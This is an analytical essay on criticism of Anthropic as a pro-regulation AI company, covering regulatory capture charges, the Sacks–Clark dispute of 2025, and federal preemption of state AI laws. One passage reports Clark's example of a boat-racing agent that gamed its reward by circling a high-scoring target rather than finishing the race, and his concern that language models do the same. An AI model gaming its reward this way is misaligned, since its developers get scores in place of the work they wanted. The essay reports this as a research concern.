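# Attacks on Anthropic as a pro-regulation company, and what they imply about industry self-governance

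## The claim about self-governance and the people who attacked Anthropic

Anthropic is an American company that develops the Claude family of AI models. It is a frontier developer, one of the few companies that train the most capable models, and it has publicly asked for laws that would bind itself and its competitors. Since 2025, that position has drawn criticism from two groups. Officials in the Trump administration and investors who want AI developed quickly accuse it of using talk of danger to obtain rules that would hurt smaller rivals. Journalists often call this camp accelerationists, a label that some of its members reject. Other critics, who take the danger seriously themselves, think a laboratory's good reputation for safety can do harm by making laws look less necessary. Both criticisms stem from the reason Anthropic gives for building AI at all.

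### Anthropic's founding premise

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, left OpenAI at the end of 2020 with the colleagues who became his co-founders. He explained why in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an interview from early 2025. The group had measured how AI systems improve as developers add computing power and data, and expected the trend to hold for models costing up to billions of dollars. They also thought OpenAI's leadership was not taking the resulting safety problems seriously.

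Anthropic explains why it builds a technology it fears in Claude's Constitution, which describes the character and conduct the company wants from its models. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the argument that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier than to leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety. The company calls this "a calculated bet".

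The bet assumes that powerful AI is "coming regardless". If Anthropic's own work speeds up the race, the company is creating some of the danger itself. Amodei answered this concern by telling a Council on Foreign Relations audience that Anthropic held back its first Claude model for roughly six months, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, partly because it did not want to set off a race. He thought the delay had cost the company real business.

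The bet also works only if a careful laboratory can do good by being at the front. One way is to publish research that others can use, and Amodei pointed to Anthropic's work on reading the inner workings of models. Another is to set an example. Anthropic was the first company to publish a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which links the capabilities of its models to the safeguards it says it will apply. Amodei said that within a few months "the other companies all followed suit". He has an interest in saying so, and copying a policy is easier than copying the conduct it describes. In February 2026, Anthropic itself dropped the RSP's pledge to pause development.

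The RSP came out in September 2023, two months after seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They agreed to have people inside and outside the company test their models before release, to protect the models against theft, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. White House officials helped shape the terms, but companies faced no penalty for breaking the commitments. Self-governance consists of policies and promises like these, which are safety rules that AI companies write, apply and enforce themselves, without legal penalties.

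### The self-governance thesis

The self-governance thesis holds that a visibly responsible laboratory makes such arrangements look adequate, and so weakens the demand for binding rules, meaning legal duties backed by penalties. The argument has four steps:

1. A laboratory binds itself by rules that it publishes.
2. Lawmakers and the public infer that AI firms can police themselves.
3. Demand for binding rules falls, or weak rules take the place of strong ones.
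4. The risk from AI ends up higher than it would otherwise be.

Anthropic clearly published rules for itself, but it is doubtful that lawmakers should infer from them that the industry can govern itself without regulation. A legislator who watches one careful company might conclude that regulation is needed, particularly if that company keeps warning that competition makes it hard to be careful. Or she might treat the company's policy as a first draft of a statute.

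The events of 2023 cannot settle whether the thesis is right, because they are one episode with many other causes. Three months after the voluntary commitments, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. According to Platformer's May 2026 column *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, the order told AI companies to run safety tests and share the results with the government before releasing new models. So the promises did not stop officials from going further. But Congress passed no statute to the same effect, and President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term. A defender of the thesis can say that the promises made legislation seem less urgent, though an opponent can reply that Congress rarely legislates on technology anyway.

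The conclusion about risk also assumes that binding rules would have made AI safer. Someone who expects safety laws to be badly drafted, or to let less careful developers abroad take the lead, could accept the earlier steps and still deny that anyone is worse off. "Than it would otherwise be" is also ambiguous, and the thesis could be true on one reading and false on another. The comparison might be with a world in which Anthropic never existed, where its rivals might have published nothing and a scandal might have forced a law through, or with one in which Anthropic builds the same models but makes no show of restraint.

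Lansing, who writes for the newsletter Hard Reset, comes close to this argument. Lansing writes that loudly acknowledging danger is good publicity, and that supporting a safety bill gives Anthropic something tangible to point to. In Lansing's view, the two together make the company look trustworthy to a suspicious public. Lansing also offers a possible example of weak rules replacing strong ones. Lansing says Anthropic opposed SB 1047, the California safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, and then endorsed SB 53, a "far weaker" bill that became law. This oversimplifies Anthropic's position on SB 1047, which shifted during 2024 as legislators amended the bill. The sequence of events also doesn't show that Anthropic's reputation had any part in the veto.

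Lansing mostly argues, though, that Anthropic "does not want AI regulation taken out of its own hands". That is a claim about intent, that the company wants self-governance and uses its reputation to keep it. The thesis can also be a claim about effect alone, that lawmakers relax regardless of what the company wants. The two claims need different evidence. Lansing cites a Politico report of October 2026 that Anthropic was quietly promoting its own bill in Congress, which would let the government block the release of a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. This does show that Anthropic wants to write the rules. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company is content to police itself, because a government power to block a release is a binding rule, however high the bar for using it.

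None of this bears on the claim about effect. Anthropic could campaign sincerely for strict laws and still, by behaving well, persuade a senator that legislation can wait. Testing this would require examining how senators vote, what reasons they give, and whether they cite the companies' own policies when they reject a bill.

A little evidence in Anthropic's S-1, the registration document an American company files before selling shares to the public, points the other way. In one of the passages Lansing reprints from the October 2026 filing, the company warns investors that regulators have used its disclosures as grounds for closer scrutiny or stricter requirements than "less transparent competitors" face. If so, openness attracts regulation. But those stricter requirements fall on Anthropic, whereas the thesis concerns rules for the whole industry. Companies also write the risk section of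 an S-1 broadly to protect themselves against later lawsuits, so it is a poor guide to how often the listed problems occur.

### Regulatory capture

The accelerationists make the opposite charge, regulatory capture, which means regulation that comes to serve the firms it regulates. In the classic 1971 statement of the idea, the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit. In the dispute over Anthropic, the supposed benefit is that regulation imposes costs that a large company can bear and its smaller rivals cannot.

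Suppose a law requires every AI developer to write a safety plan, pay for an audit and file reports, and that complying costs $2 million a year regardless of the developer's size. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year, but 20% for a start-up that takes in $10 million. The start-up may have to raise its prices, sell itself or close. The large company could therefore be rid of a competitor at little expense, which would give it a reason to lobby for the law even if the law did nothing for safety.

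The result depends on the cost being fixed and the law applying to the start-up. If legislators apply the same duties only to developers above some level of revenue or computing power, only the large company pays. So nobody can judge a charge of capture without reading the thresholds in the bill. A rule can also severely harm small firms even if its backers cared only about safety. Critics who accuse Anthropic of capture are usually talking about its motive.

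In its S-1, Anthropic tells investors that the rules it advocates could slow its growth "relative to competitors", which is the opposite of what regulatory capture is supposed to achieve. Again, the type of document weakens the evidence, because a list of risks leaves out the ways a law might help the company.

One critic thus expects Anthropic to leave the country with too little law, and the other expects too much. Both could be right about the same law if it required a lot of paperwork but prevented little harm. It would burden small companies and disappoint people who fear AI.

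Vice President JD Vance made the capture argument at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. According to Roll Call's transcript, *Remarks* (2025), he said that restricting AI's development now would "unfairly benefit incumbents" and paralyse a promising technology. His example was the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. He said smaller firms faced endless compliance costs or the risk of massive fines, and some had blocked European users. He promised that American law would keep "big tech, little tech" and everyone else on a level playing field. Kowatek's *In Paris, JD Vance skewers EU AI rules, lauds US tech supremacy* reproduces a later passage in which he said that when a "massive incumbent" requests safety regulation, officials should ask whether it would benefit the public or the incumbent.

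That passage names no company. Platformer reads it as suggesting that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors. The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Vance's question is fair to ask of any firm that lobbies for rules, but the question alone doesn't establish the firm's motive. The GDPR is a loose comparison, because it covers almost any business that handles personal data in Europe, while a law on frontier models might cover only a few companies. In early 2025, "massive incumbent" described Google or Microsoft better than Anthropic, which was much younger and smaller.

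### David Sacks, Sriram Krishnan and Andreessen Horowitz

Eight months after the Paris speech, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, applied the argument to Anthropic by name, accusing it of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering".

Sacks is a venture capitalist and a partner at Craft Ventures, which he co-founded in 2017. Trump appointed him in December 2024 as a special government employee, a temporary status that allows 130 days of work in any twelve months. On 26 March 2026 he said that his time in the post was over and that he would co-chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to The Straits Times' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down*. Trump had appointed the council's first members a day earlier, according to The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council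 of Advisors* (2026).

His investments were disputed for much of his time in office. Axios (2025) reported in June 2025 that, according to a White House memo, Sacks was selling his holdings in large AI companies such as Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. He and Craft Ventures still kept more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), an NPR report. The White House had granted him ethics waivers to do so. Kathleen Clark, a specialist in government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called them "sham ethics waivers" that let him profit from his position. Sacks replied on his podcast that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars in holdings, that the job had cost him money, and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers and found no conflict. In a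 September 2025 letter, Senator Warren's office (2025) also pressed him on whether he had overstayed the 130 days.

The sale of the xAI stake matters because xAI competes directly with Anthropic. The remaining investments gave Sacks a more general interest in light regulation. It is hard to judge from the number 400 how strong that interest was, since a company with "ties to AI" can be one that trains models or one that builds software on top of them, and a law on frontier developers would mostly not affect the second kind.

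Sacks remained influential after leaving office. In the spring of 2026 he persuaded Trump to delay an executive order on government review of new models before their release, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Top Trump artificial intelligence adviser to leave the White House*. The article also notes that the ethics rules for serving officials no longer apply to former ones.

Sriram Krishnan was the White House's senior policy adviser on AI and worked more closely with Sacks than with anyone else. He had held product jobs at Microsoft, Facebook and Twitter before becoming a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in late 2020. In November 2024 he announced that he would leave the firm at the end of the year, and Trump named him as an adviser on 22 December, according to Axios' *What to know about Sriram Krishnan, whose AI appointment sparked MAGA outrage*. In office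 he helped write the administration's AI Action Plan and an executive order against state AI laws. On 6 June 2026 he posted that he would leave the White House at the end of the month, as Financial Express' *Trump’s Indian-origin AI advisor steps down* reported. Sacks said that Krishnan would continue as an outside adviser, according to The Straits Times' *Trump AI policy adviser Krishnan is giving up White House role*. By October he was raising a fund of about $500 million to invest in AI, according to three unnamed people cited in The Information's *Ex-Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishnan Targets Raising a $500 Million Venture Fund*. His income may now be connected to the policies he helped write, though the fund doesn't show what motivated him in government.

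Andreessen Horowitz has the largest and most obvious interest of the three. Ilya Strebulaev of Stanford and Blake Jackson of Ohio State ranked it first among venture investors in AI, according to Newcomer's *Anthropic’s Pending IPO Has Silicon Valley on the Edge of Its Seat*. In August 2026 the firm raised another $1.1 billion for AI infrastructure, including chips and robots (Deutscher, 2026, *Andreessen Horowitz raises $1.1B AI infrastructure fund for chips, robots and more*). It had spent months lobbying for Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. Its co-founder Marc Andreessen defended the idea on behalf of "Little Tech", his name for start-ups, and wrote that a patchwork of fifty state laws "is a startup killer".

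Start-ups wanted that order, but OpenAI and Google also lobbied for it, Michigan Public reports. That would be odd if state rules protected large companies from small ones. Venture capital firms are not all on one side either. Menlo Ventures, Lightspeed and ICONIQ had to grow to invest as much as Anthropic wanted, according to Newcomer, and they stand to gain if its share sale goes well.

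## The exchange between David Sacks and Jack Clark, October 2025

Sacks was suspicious of Anthropic's warnings months before he accused the company of regulatory capture. In late May 2025, Amodei said in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Sacks responded that month on All-In, the podcast he co-hosts. According to Freedom Bunker, a partisan site that takes his side, he said Anthropic had a pattern of taking "what could be a legitimate concern" and announcing the most sensational version of it. He also cited the company's earlier warnings that AI could help people make biological weapons. Sacks agreed that mass job losses and AI beyond human control were reasonable worries, but he saw no evidence for this level of alarm and suspected an agenda.

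Sacks also overstated the forecast he was criticising. He described it as "something like 50% of white collar jobs" being lost, which leaves out both "entry-level" and "could".

### What Clark's essay asked for

Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy. He was a technology journalist before he joined OpenAI, where he worked with Amodei. On 13 October 2025 he published the essay "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", the text of a talk he had given at a conference in Berkeley (Clark (2025), in *Import AI 431*). He used "optimism" to mean the belief that very powerful AI is possible, may arrive soon, and can be made to work for people.

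Clark gave two main reasons for fear. The first was that AI systems learn to pursue the measure they are rewarded on, which only roughly matches what their developers want. He and Amodei wrote about an example in December 2016, a program they had trained to play a boat-racing video game. It earned points for hitting certain targets, so it drove in circles through the same high-scoring barrel, repeatedly set the boat on fire and never finished the race. Clark thinks language models have the same problem. His second reason was that AI systems had begun to write parts of the code used to build their successors. He said this was not yet self-improving AI, but he could see a path to it.

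The essay's imagery is much more dramatic than these arguments. Clark compared humanity to a child who is scared of shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light, and finds that the shapes are real creatures. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, which is also scathing about Sacks, called the analogies "tortured" and the speculation self-serving.

Clark's policy requests were modest. He wanted AI companies to listen more to labour groups, social groups and religious leaders. He urged people to "force us" to share economic data, to monitor products for harm to children and to mental health, and to publish details about misaligned systems, meaning AI whose goals differ from what its developers intended. He did not endorse a bill or ask for a licensing system, a new agency or a pause in development. But he wanted disclosure to be compulsory, so he wasn't claiming that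 Anthropic's own policies were enough.

One passage gives some support to a more suspicious reading, that Clark planned to use public fear to win stricter rules later. He wrote that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", and that some crisis would surely come. In context, he was explaining why companies should find out what the public worries about before a crisis happens, but he did expect the crisis to change which laws were possible.

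### Sacks's reply and the quarrel that followed

Sacks replied on X the next day that Anthropic was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" harming start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, Bloomberg).

The claim that Anthropic was the reason states were adopting AI laws is weak, and Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* found little evidence for it. Anthropic had spent $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, nearly three times as much as in the previous quarter, but OpenAI had spent more in 2024 than Anthropic had so far in 2025. Anthropic was the only major AI company to publicly support SB 53, the California transparency law, before it passed. That support may have helped the bill, but it can't explain why states across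 the country were adopting AI laws.

Krishnan shared one of Sacks's posts and extended the attack to groups that campaign about AI risk. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) summarises his argument that these groups, and the effective altruism movement to which many of them have ties, had traditionally been allies of the left and were angry about losing influence. (Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time, and some consider preventing AI catastrophes a high priority.) Krishnan called the groups an "AI safety industrial complex" that was trying to "sneak in" laws for the whole country through California. "Sneak in" is unfair, because California's legislature passes its bills in public. But Krishnan was right that a law there has national effects, because most of the leading American laboratories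 are based in the state.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said Anthropic had supported SB 53 only because Congress had made no progress, and would have preferred a single federal standard. He compared disclosure rules to the labels on food and medicine, and argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could help the whole industry. He added on X that working with start-ups had changed the company's views on regulation, Gizmodo reported.

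Clark also said that openness now could help AI avoid the "reactive, restrictive" regulation that he thought nuclear power had faced. This is a reason for a company to support light rules to avoid heavy ones, which fits poorly with Sacks's picture of a firm that wants burdensome regulation. It is relevant to the self-governance thesis, though, because a modest disclosure law might satisfy legislators who would otherwise have passed something stronger.

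About a week after Clark's essay, Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and major Democratic donor, defended Anthropic. He called the company "one of the good guys", along with Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, and criticised unnamed laboratories whose bots "sometimes go full-fascist". 404 Media took this as a jab at Elon Musk's xAI. Hoffman disclosed that Greylock, the venture capital firm where he is a partner, had invested in Anthropic, so he had a financial reason to praise the company.

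Sacks answered by calling Hoffman the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump, and Musk agreed. Neither man addressed what Hoffman had said about safety. In another post, Sacks wrote that the real issue was Anthropic's agenda to "backdoor Woke AI" and other regulations through Democratic states. "Woke AI" is a conservative term for models with a left-wing bias. Sacks's complaint is an odd one about SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety protocols.

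Sacks denied targeting Anthropic. When Bloomberg suggested that his criticism was fuelling federal scrutiny of the company, he replied that "nothing could be further from the truth". He noted that the White House had recently approved the Claude app for government use, and said Anthropic had chosen to present itself as a foe of the administration, according to Nolan.

In November, Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy donors and the organisations they fund (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies tech culture and had mapped hundreds of groups concerned with AI risk. She estimated that a few donors connected to effective altruism had given more than $1 billion to study or reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity. By far the largest donor was Open Philanthropy, the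 grant-making organisation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Sacks called the donations "propaganda money". As evidence that they had worked, he cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% of Americans.

The source of the billion dollars is relevant to the politics of AI, but much of the money can't have been spent on publicity if the total includes technical research, which Open Philanthropy funds. The poll also doesn't show that the donors caused the gap between China and the United States, since the two countries differ in many other ways. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the fears the donors emphasise. If he's right, the campaign either failed to spread its main message or had little to do with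 public opinion. Open Philanthropy said it supported nonpartisan work on both AI's risks and its benefits.

### Amodei's statement of 21 October

Amodei responded to the October attacks in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He opened by agreeing with recent remarks by Vice President Vance about maximising the good that AI does and minimising the harm. He did not name Sacks or use the phrase "regulatory capture".

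A long section then described Anthropic's work with the administration, including a two-year Pentagon agreement worth $200 million, an offer of Claude across the federal government for $1, and praise for Trump's AI Action Plan. Amodei had also attended an energy summit with the president, and other executives had gone to White House events on health care and education. These facts count against the suggestion that Anthropic was a foe of the administration, but they are irrelevant to the charge of regulatory capture, because a company can sell software to the Pentagon while lobbying for rules that hurt its competitors.

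Amodei also responded to Sacks's criticism of Anthropic for hiring officials from the Biden administration. He said the company had hired both Republicans and Democrats, and that its advisory council included senior former Trump officials.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had objected to just one proposed amendment to Trump's budget bill, the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. This describes the disagreement narrowly, since he had also criticised the administration for being too lax about exports of advanced chips to China. He repeated that argument later in the statement, but presented it as agreement with Republican senators Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley.

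Amodei's most direct answer to Sacks concerned start-ups. SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Amodei said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He also said that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic customers, so harming them would make no sense. The exemption is a good reply, but the point about customers is less convincing. A start-up that builds an app on Claude is a customer, while one that trains its own model, or helps others use a free one, is a competitor. Anthropic could want its customers to flourish and still benefit if these competitors struggled.

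Finally, Amodei rejected the claim that Claude was unusually biased. He cited a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which found an earlier Claude model less politically biased than most competitors' models. He also cited Stanford research on how users perceived bias. For the newest models, he relied on Anthropic's own tests.

The statement left out any defence of the warnings themselves. Amodei promised to speak honestly about risks, but he gave no evidence about jobs or biological weapons and did not respond to the word "fear-mongering". He came closer in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker blamed him for turning the public against AI. Amodei replied that the public's negative view came from "a crisis of trust", and that the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised, according to Kahn (2026), in *David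 Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*

### Whether Anthropic exaggerated the dangers

Sacks's accusation combines three claims: that Anthropic exaggerated the dangers of AI, that it did so for commercial reasons, and that the rules it wants would favour it over smaller companies. Any one of these could be true without the others.

Sacks was right that the figures in Amodei's forecast about jobs went beyond the direct evidence at the time. Axios mentioned 6,000 layoffs at Microsoft, 1,500 at Walmart and 500 at the security company CrowdStrike, which is very few in a country with well over 100 million workers. Amodei was mostly extrapolating from how quickly AI was improving. That is a reasonable basis for telling people to prepare, but not for predicting whether unemployment will be 6% or 20%.

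More than a year later, unemployment has not risen as Amodei feared. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained*). The rate was 4.2% in June. He found that unemployment had not worsened for workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate, relative to workers whose jobs contain few. He also did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year. One reason he gave is that AI's abilities are still uneven. Every occupation he examined included tasks that Claude could not handle, and people still had to direct it and catch its mistakes.

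Young workers may be doing worse. McCrory found that hiring had softened for young people in jobs highly exposed to AI. Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who have tracked the same group, found no widespread displacement in August 2026, but they did find that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. Amodei said the damage would begin with roughly this group, though a 19% gap for one age group is far from the loss of half of all entry-level office jobs.

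The forecast could still come true, because the five years run until May 2030. The early end of Amodei's range has already proved wrong, and unemployment would have to more than double from its June level to reach 10%. His position has also shifted. According to Lichtenberg, he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" in January 2026. In May he suggested that automating 90% of a job could make workers more productive at the remaining 10%, and in June he again warned of lasting job losses. He seems quite uncertain about this, which the headline figures don't convey.

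The evidence about biological weapons is harder to interpret because AI could help different people in different ways. A novice might need help with practical laboratory work, which Hong and colleagues tested in a randomised trial published in February 2026. Some novices could use AI models from mid-2025, others had only the internet, and both groups attempted laboratory tasks similar to those involved in making a virus. Few people in either group completed the whole sequence, and the group with AI did not do significantly better. This is evidence against the idea that chatbots had turned amateurs into capable virologists by 2025. It is much weaker evidence about the stronger models of 2026, or about people who already have training.

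A more skilled attacker might use AI to get around the checks that DNA manufacturers run on their orders. In the same newsletter issue as his essay, Clark described a study in which researchers at Microsoft and several other organisations used AI tools to design more than 76,000 variants of 72 dangerous proteins. They found that screening software could not reliably detect the variants. Updates to the software helped, but some variants still got through. The researchers did not make any of the proteins, so they didn't show that the variants would work as weapons.

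Clark introduced this study by writing that AI systems were "about to break bioweapon-non-proliferation". The line is partly a joke, but it's a good example of what Sacks was complaining about, because the study found a serious weakness in one safeguard and Clark described something much bigger in his headline. Sacks had a point about how Anthropic's leaders sometimes talk, even though people who work on biosecurity have good reason to care about such a weakness.

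### Whether the motive was commercial

Even if Anthropic exaggerated the risks, it might have done so sincerely, because people who are frightened of something often overestimate the danger. To show that the motive was commercial, Sacks would need evidence such as internal messages in which executives doubted their own warnings, or testimony from former employees who heard them discuss using regulation against competitors. Lobbying documents would also help if they showed Anthropic asking for different rules in private than in public.

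The evidence produced so far is much weaker. Speakers on the May 2025 podcast suggested that Anthropic's warnings coincided with its fundraising, but the company raises money so often that almost any warning would fall near a funding round. Its lobbying expenses show that it wants to influence legislation, which nobody denies, but they don't show why.

In August 2026, Baker claimed on All-In that people he trusted had told him Amodei said Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". If he said this, it would suggest extraordinary commercial ambition, but not that he invented dangers to achieve it. Anthropic's communications chief called the story "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks pointed out that Amodei himself had not directly denied it, as Kahn reported. The quotation is weak evidence because it is second-hand, its sources are anonymous, and the company denies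 it.

After Amodei published new proposals for AI legislation at the end of November 2026, Sacks accused him of saying one thing while his lobbyists did another. A documented gap between Amodei's public statements and his lobbyists' actions would be evidence about motive. Freedom Bunker quotes the accusation but gives no details of what the lobbyists had requested.

There is better evidence that the fear is genuine. Clark and Amodei were writing about the dangers of badly specified goals in 2016, years before Anthropic existed. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, drew on long experience of corporate spin to conclude that the two men "aren't faking it". This is one reporter's impression, but some of Anthropic's harshest critics on the safety side agree. Liron Shapira, a commentator who thinks the company should not be building such AI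 at all, accepts that its employees are worried. He objects that by building AI anyway, Anthropic makes it seem acceptable for everyone else. His objection is close to the self-governance thesis, and it doesn't depend on anyone at Anthropic lying.

Some of the company's choices also seem to have cost it money. Amodei says Anthropic gave up significant revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control. He has also suggested a tax of perhaps 3% on AI companies' revenue from their models, though he acknowledged it was not in his economic interest. He risked little by suggesting it, since Congress was not about to adopt it, but quarrelling with the White House was riskier. Axios judged in *New AI battle* (2025) that Anthropic's position would not help it in Trump's Washington, though it might help recruit researchers who care about safety.

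Recruitment is also a commercial benefit, and there are others. 404 Media noted that many critics of the AI industry think warnings about powerful AI make the companies building it look more valuable. Anthropic's leaders can believe what they say and also profit from saying it. When their beliefs and interests favor the same decision, outsiders can't tell which one led to it. Outsiders learn more from cases where safety conflicts with the company's interests.

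The same caution applies to Sacks. In July 2025, Craft Ventures backed Vultron, a start-up that makes AI tools for federal contractors, and Vultron's announcement of the $22 million round mentioned his White House role, according to Gizmodo. His argument about Anthropic could still be right despite this investment, as could Anthropic's warnings despite its revenue.

Sacks later put less weight on motive. On All-In in March 2026, he allowed that Anthropic might have acted for ideological reasons, according to a paraphrase by MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative group. "Regardless," he said, requiring Washington's permission to release models or sell chips would be "a form of regulatory capture", because it would create barriers that new companies could not overcome. In October he had called regulatory capture Anthropic's strategy, which implies intent. His later claim is about effects,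 so it could be true even if Amodei is sincere. Amodei answered in August that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Which of them is right depends on which laws Anthropic supported and opposed, and who would have had to obey them.

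## The dispute over state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

States have written most of America's AI laws because Congress has passed few. An economist at the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Only a handful concern frontier developers. Since 2025, much of the technology industry and the White House have sought federal preemption, which would block or override state laws on the same subject. Anthropic opposed the first attempt and supported California's SB 53, one of the laws that later attempts would weaken or remove.

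### The ten-year moratorium

In spring 2025, House Republicans added a clause to Trump's budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version linked the pause to $500 million in new broadband money, as Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* describes. Sacks supported the measure, which was the top priority for Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

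Amodei argued against the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a *New York Times* essay that June. He thought ten years was far too long when AI was changing so quickly, and he objected to blocking the states while Congress had no standard. Instead, he proposed a federal rule requiring frontier developers to publish how they test their models and reduce the risks.

Many others opposed the moratorium too, including 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried that it would block state laws on children's safety and privacy. She briefly agreed with Senator Ted Cruz to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws, but the deal collapsed. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Anthropic deserves little of the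 credit or blame for that margin. In remarks reprinted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Senator Maria Cantwell, who sponsored the amendment with Blackburn, defended state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and autonomous vehicles, which have little to do with frontier safety.

### The executive order and the White House framework

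Supporters of preemption then tried to add it to the annual defence bill and failed again, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026). On 11 December 2025, Trump instead issued an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025).

A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order relies on lawsuits and funding conditions. Trump told the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The Commerce Secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and states with listed laws would lose access to some federal broadband funds. Trump also asked agencies to consider attaching similar conditions to other grants. The order included Sacks's post among those to consult about which laws to challenge, and made him jointly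 responsible for drafting a bill to preempt them.

The order criticised only one state law by name, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. But it also told the Commerce Secretary to identify laws that force AI developers to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment. That could include SB 53, which is mainly a disclosure law. In March 2026, Axios' *AI+ Government* named the frontier AI laws of California and New York as the most likely first targets.

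On 20 March, in its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the White House asked Congress to let states keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, and their control over zoning and their own use of AI. It also asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development and from penalising developers for crimes that other people commit with their models.

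The framework offered little to replace state rules on frontier models. It recommended that national security agencies have enough technical expertise to understand such models and plan for their dangers, and that Congress rely on existing regulators and "industry-led standards" rather than create a new rulemaking body. If Congress had adopted it as written, states would probably have lost the power to enforce SB 53, and frontier developers would have returned to something close to self-governance. The White House justified this by saying that AI development crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security, and that differing state laws would make the country less competitive. It did not cite good behaviour at the laboratories as a reason.

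### Pressure on Republican states

The administration also contacted state legislators directly, and the best-documented cases involve its own party. In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed HB 286, which used the same thresholds as SB 53 and required large developers to publish safety plans. On 12 February 2026, a White House office wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the letter gave no legal reason. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Fifty Republican state lawmakers then complained to Trump about pressure on Utah and other states, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026).

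Bills in Nebraska and Tennessee at first closely resembled the California and New York laws, but legislators narrowed both to chatbots after talking to the White House. Axios' *Scoop* (April 2026) cites people familiar with the talks who described them as pressure to weaken or drop the bills. A White House official said only that the administration was eager to work with partners on the president's framework. The Tennessee sponsor, Republican senator Ken Yager, gave the best evidence when he told a committee on 7 April, "This bill was amended at the suggestion of the White House", and said a phone call that morning had led to the amendment. In Missouri, opponents of a bill on AI liability warned that the state could lose $900 million in broadband funding, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*.

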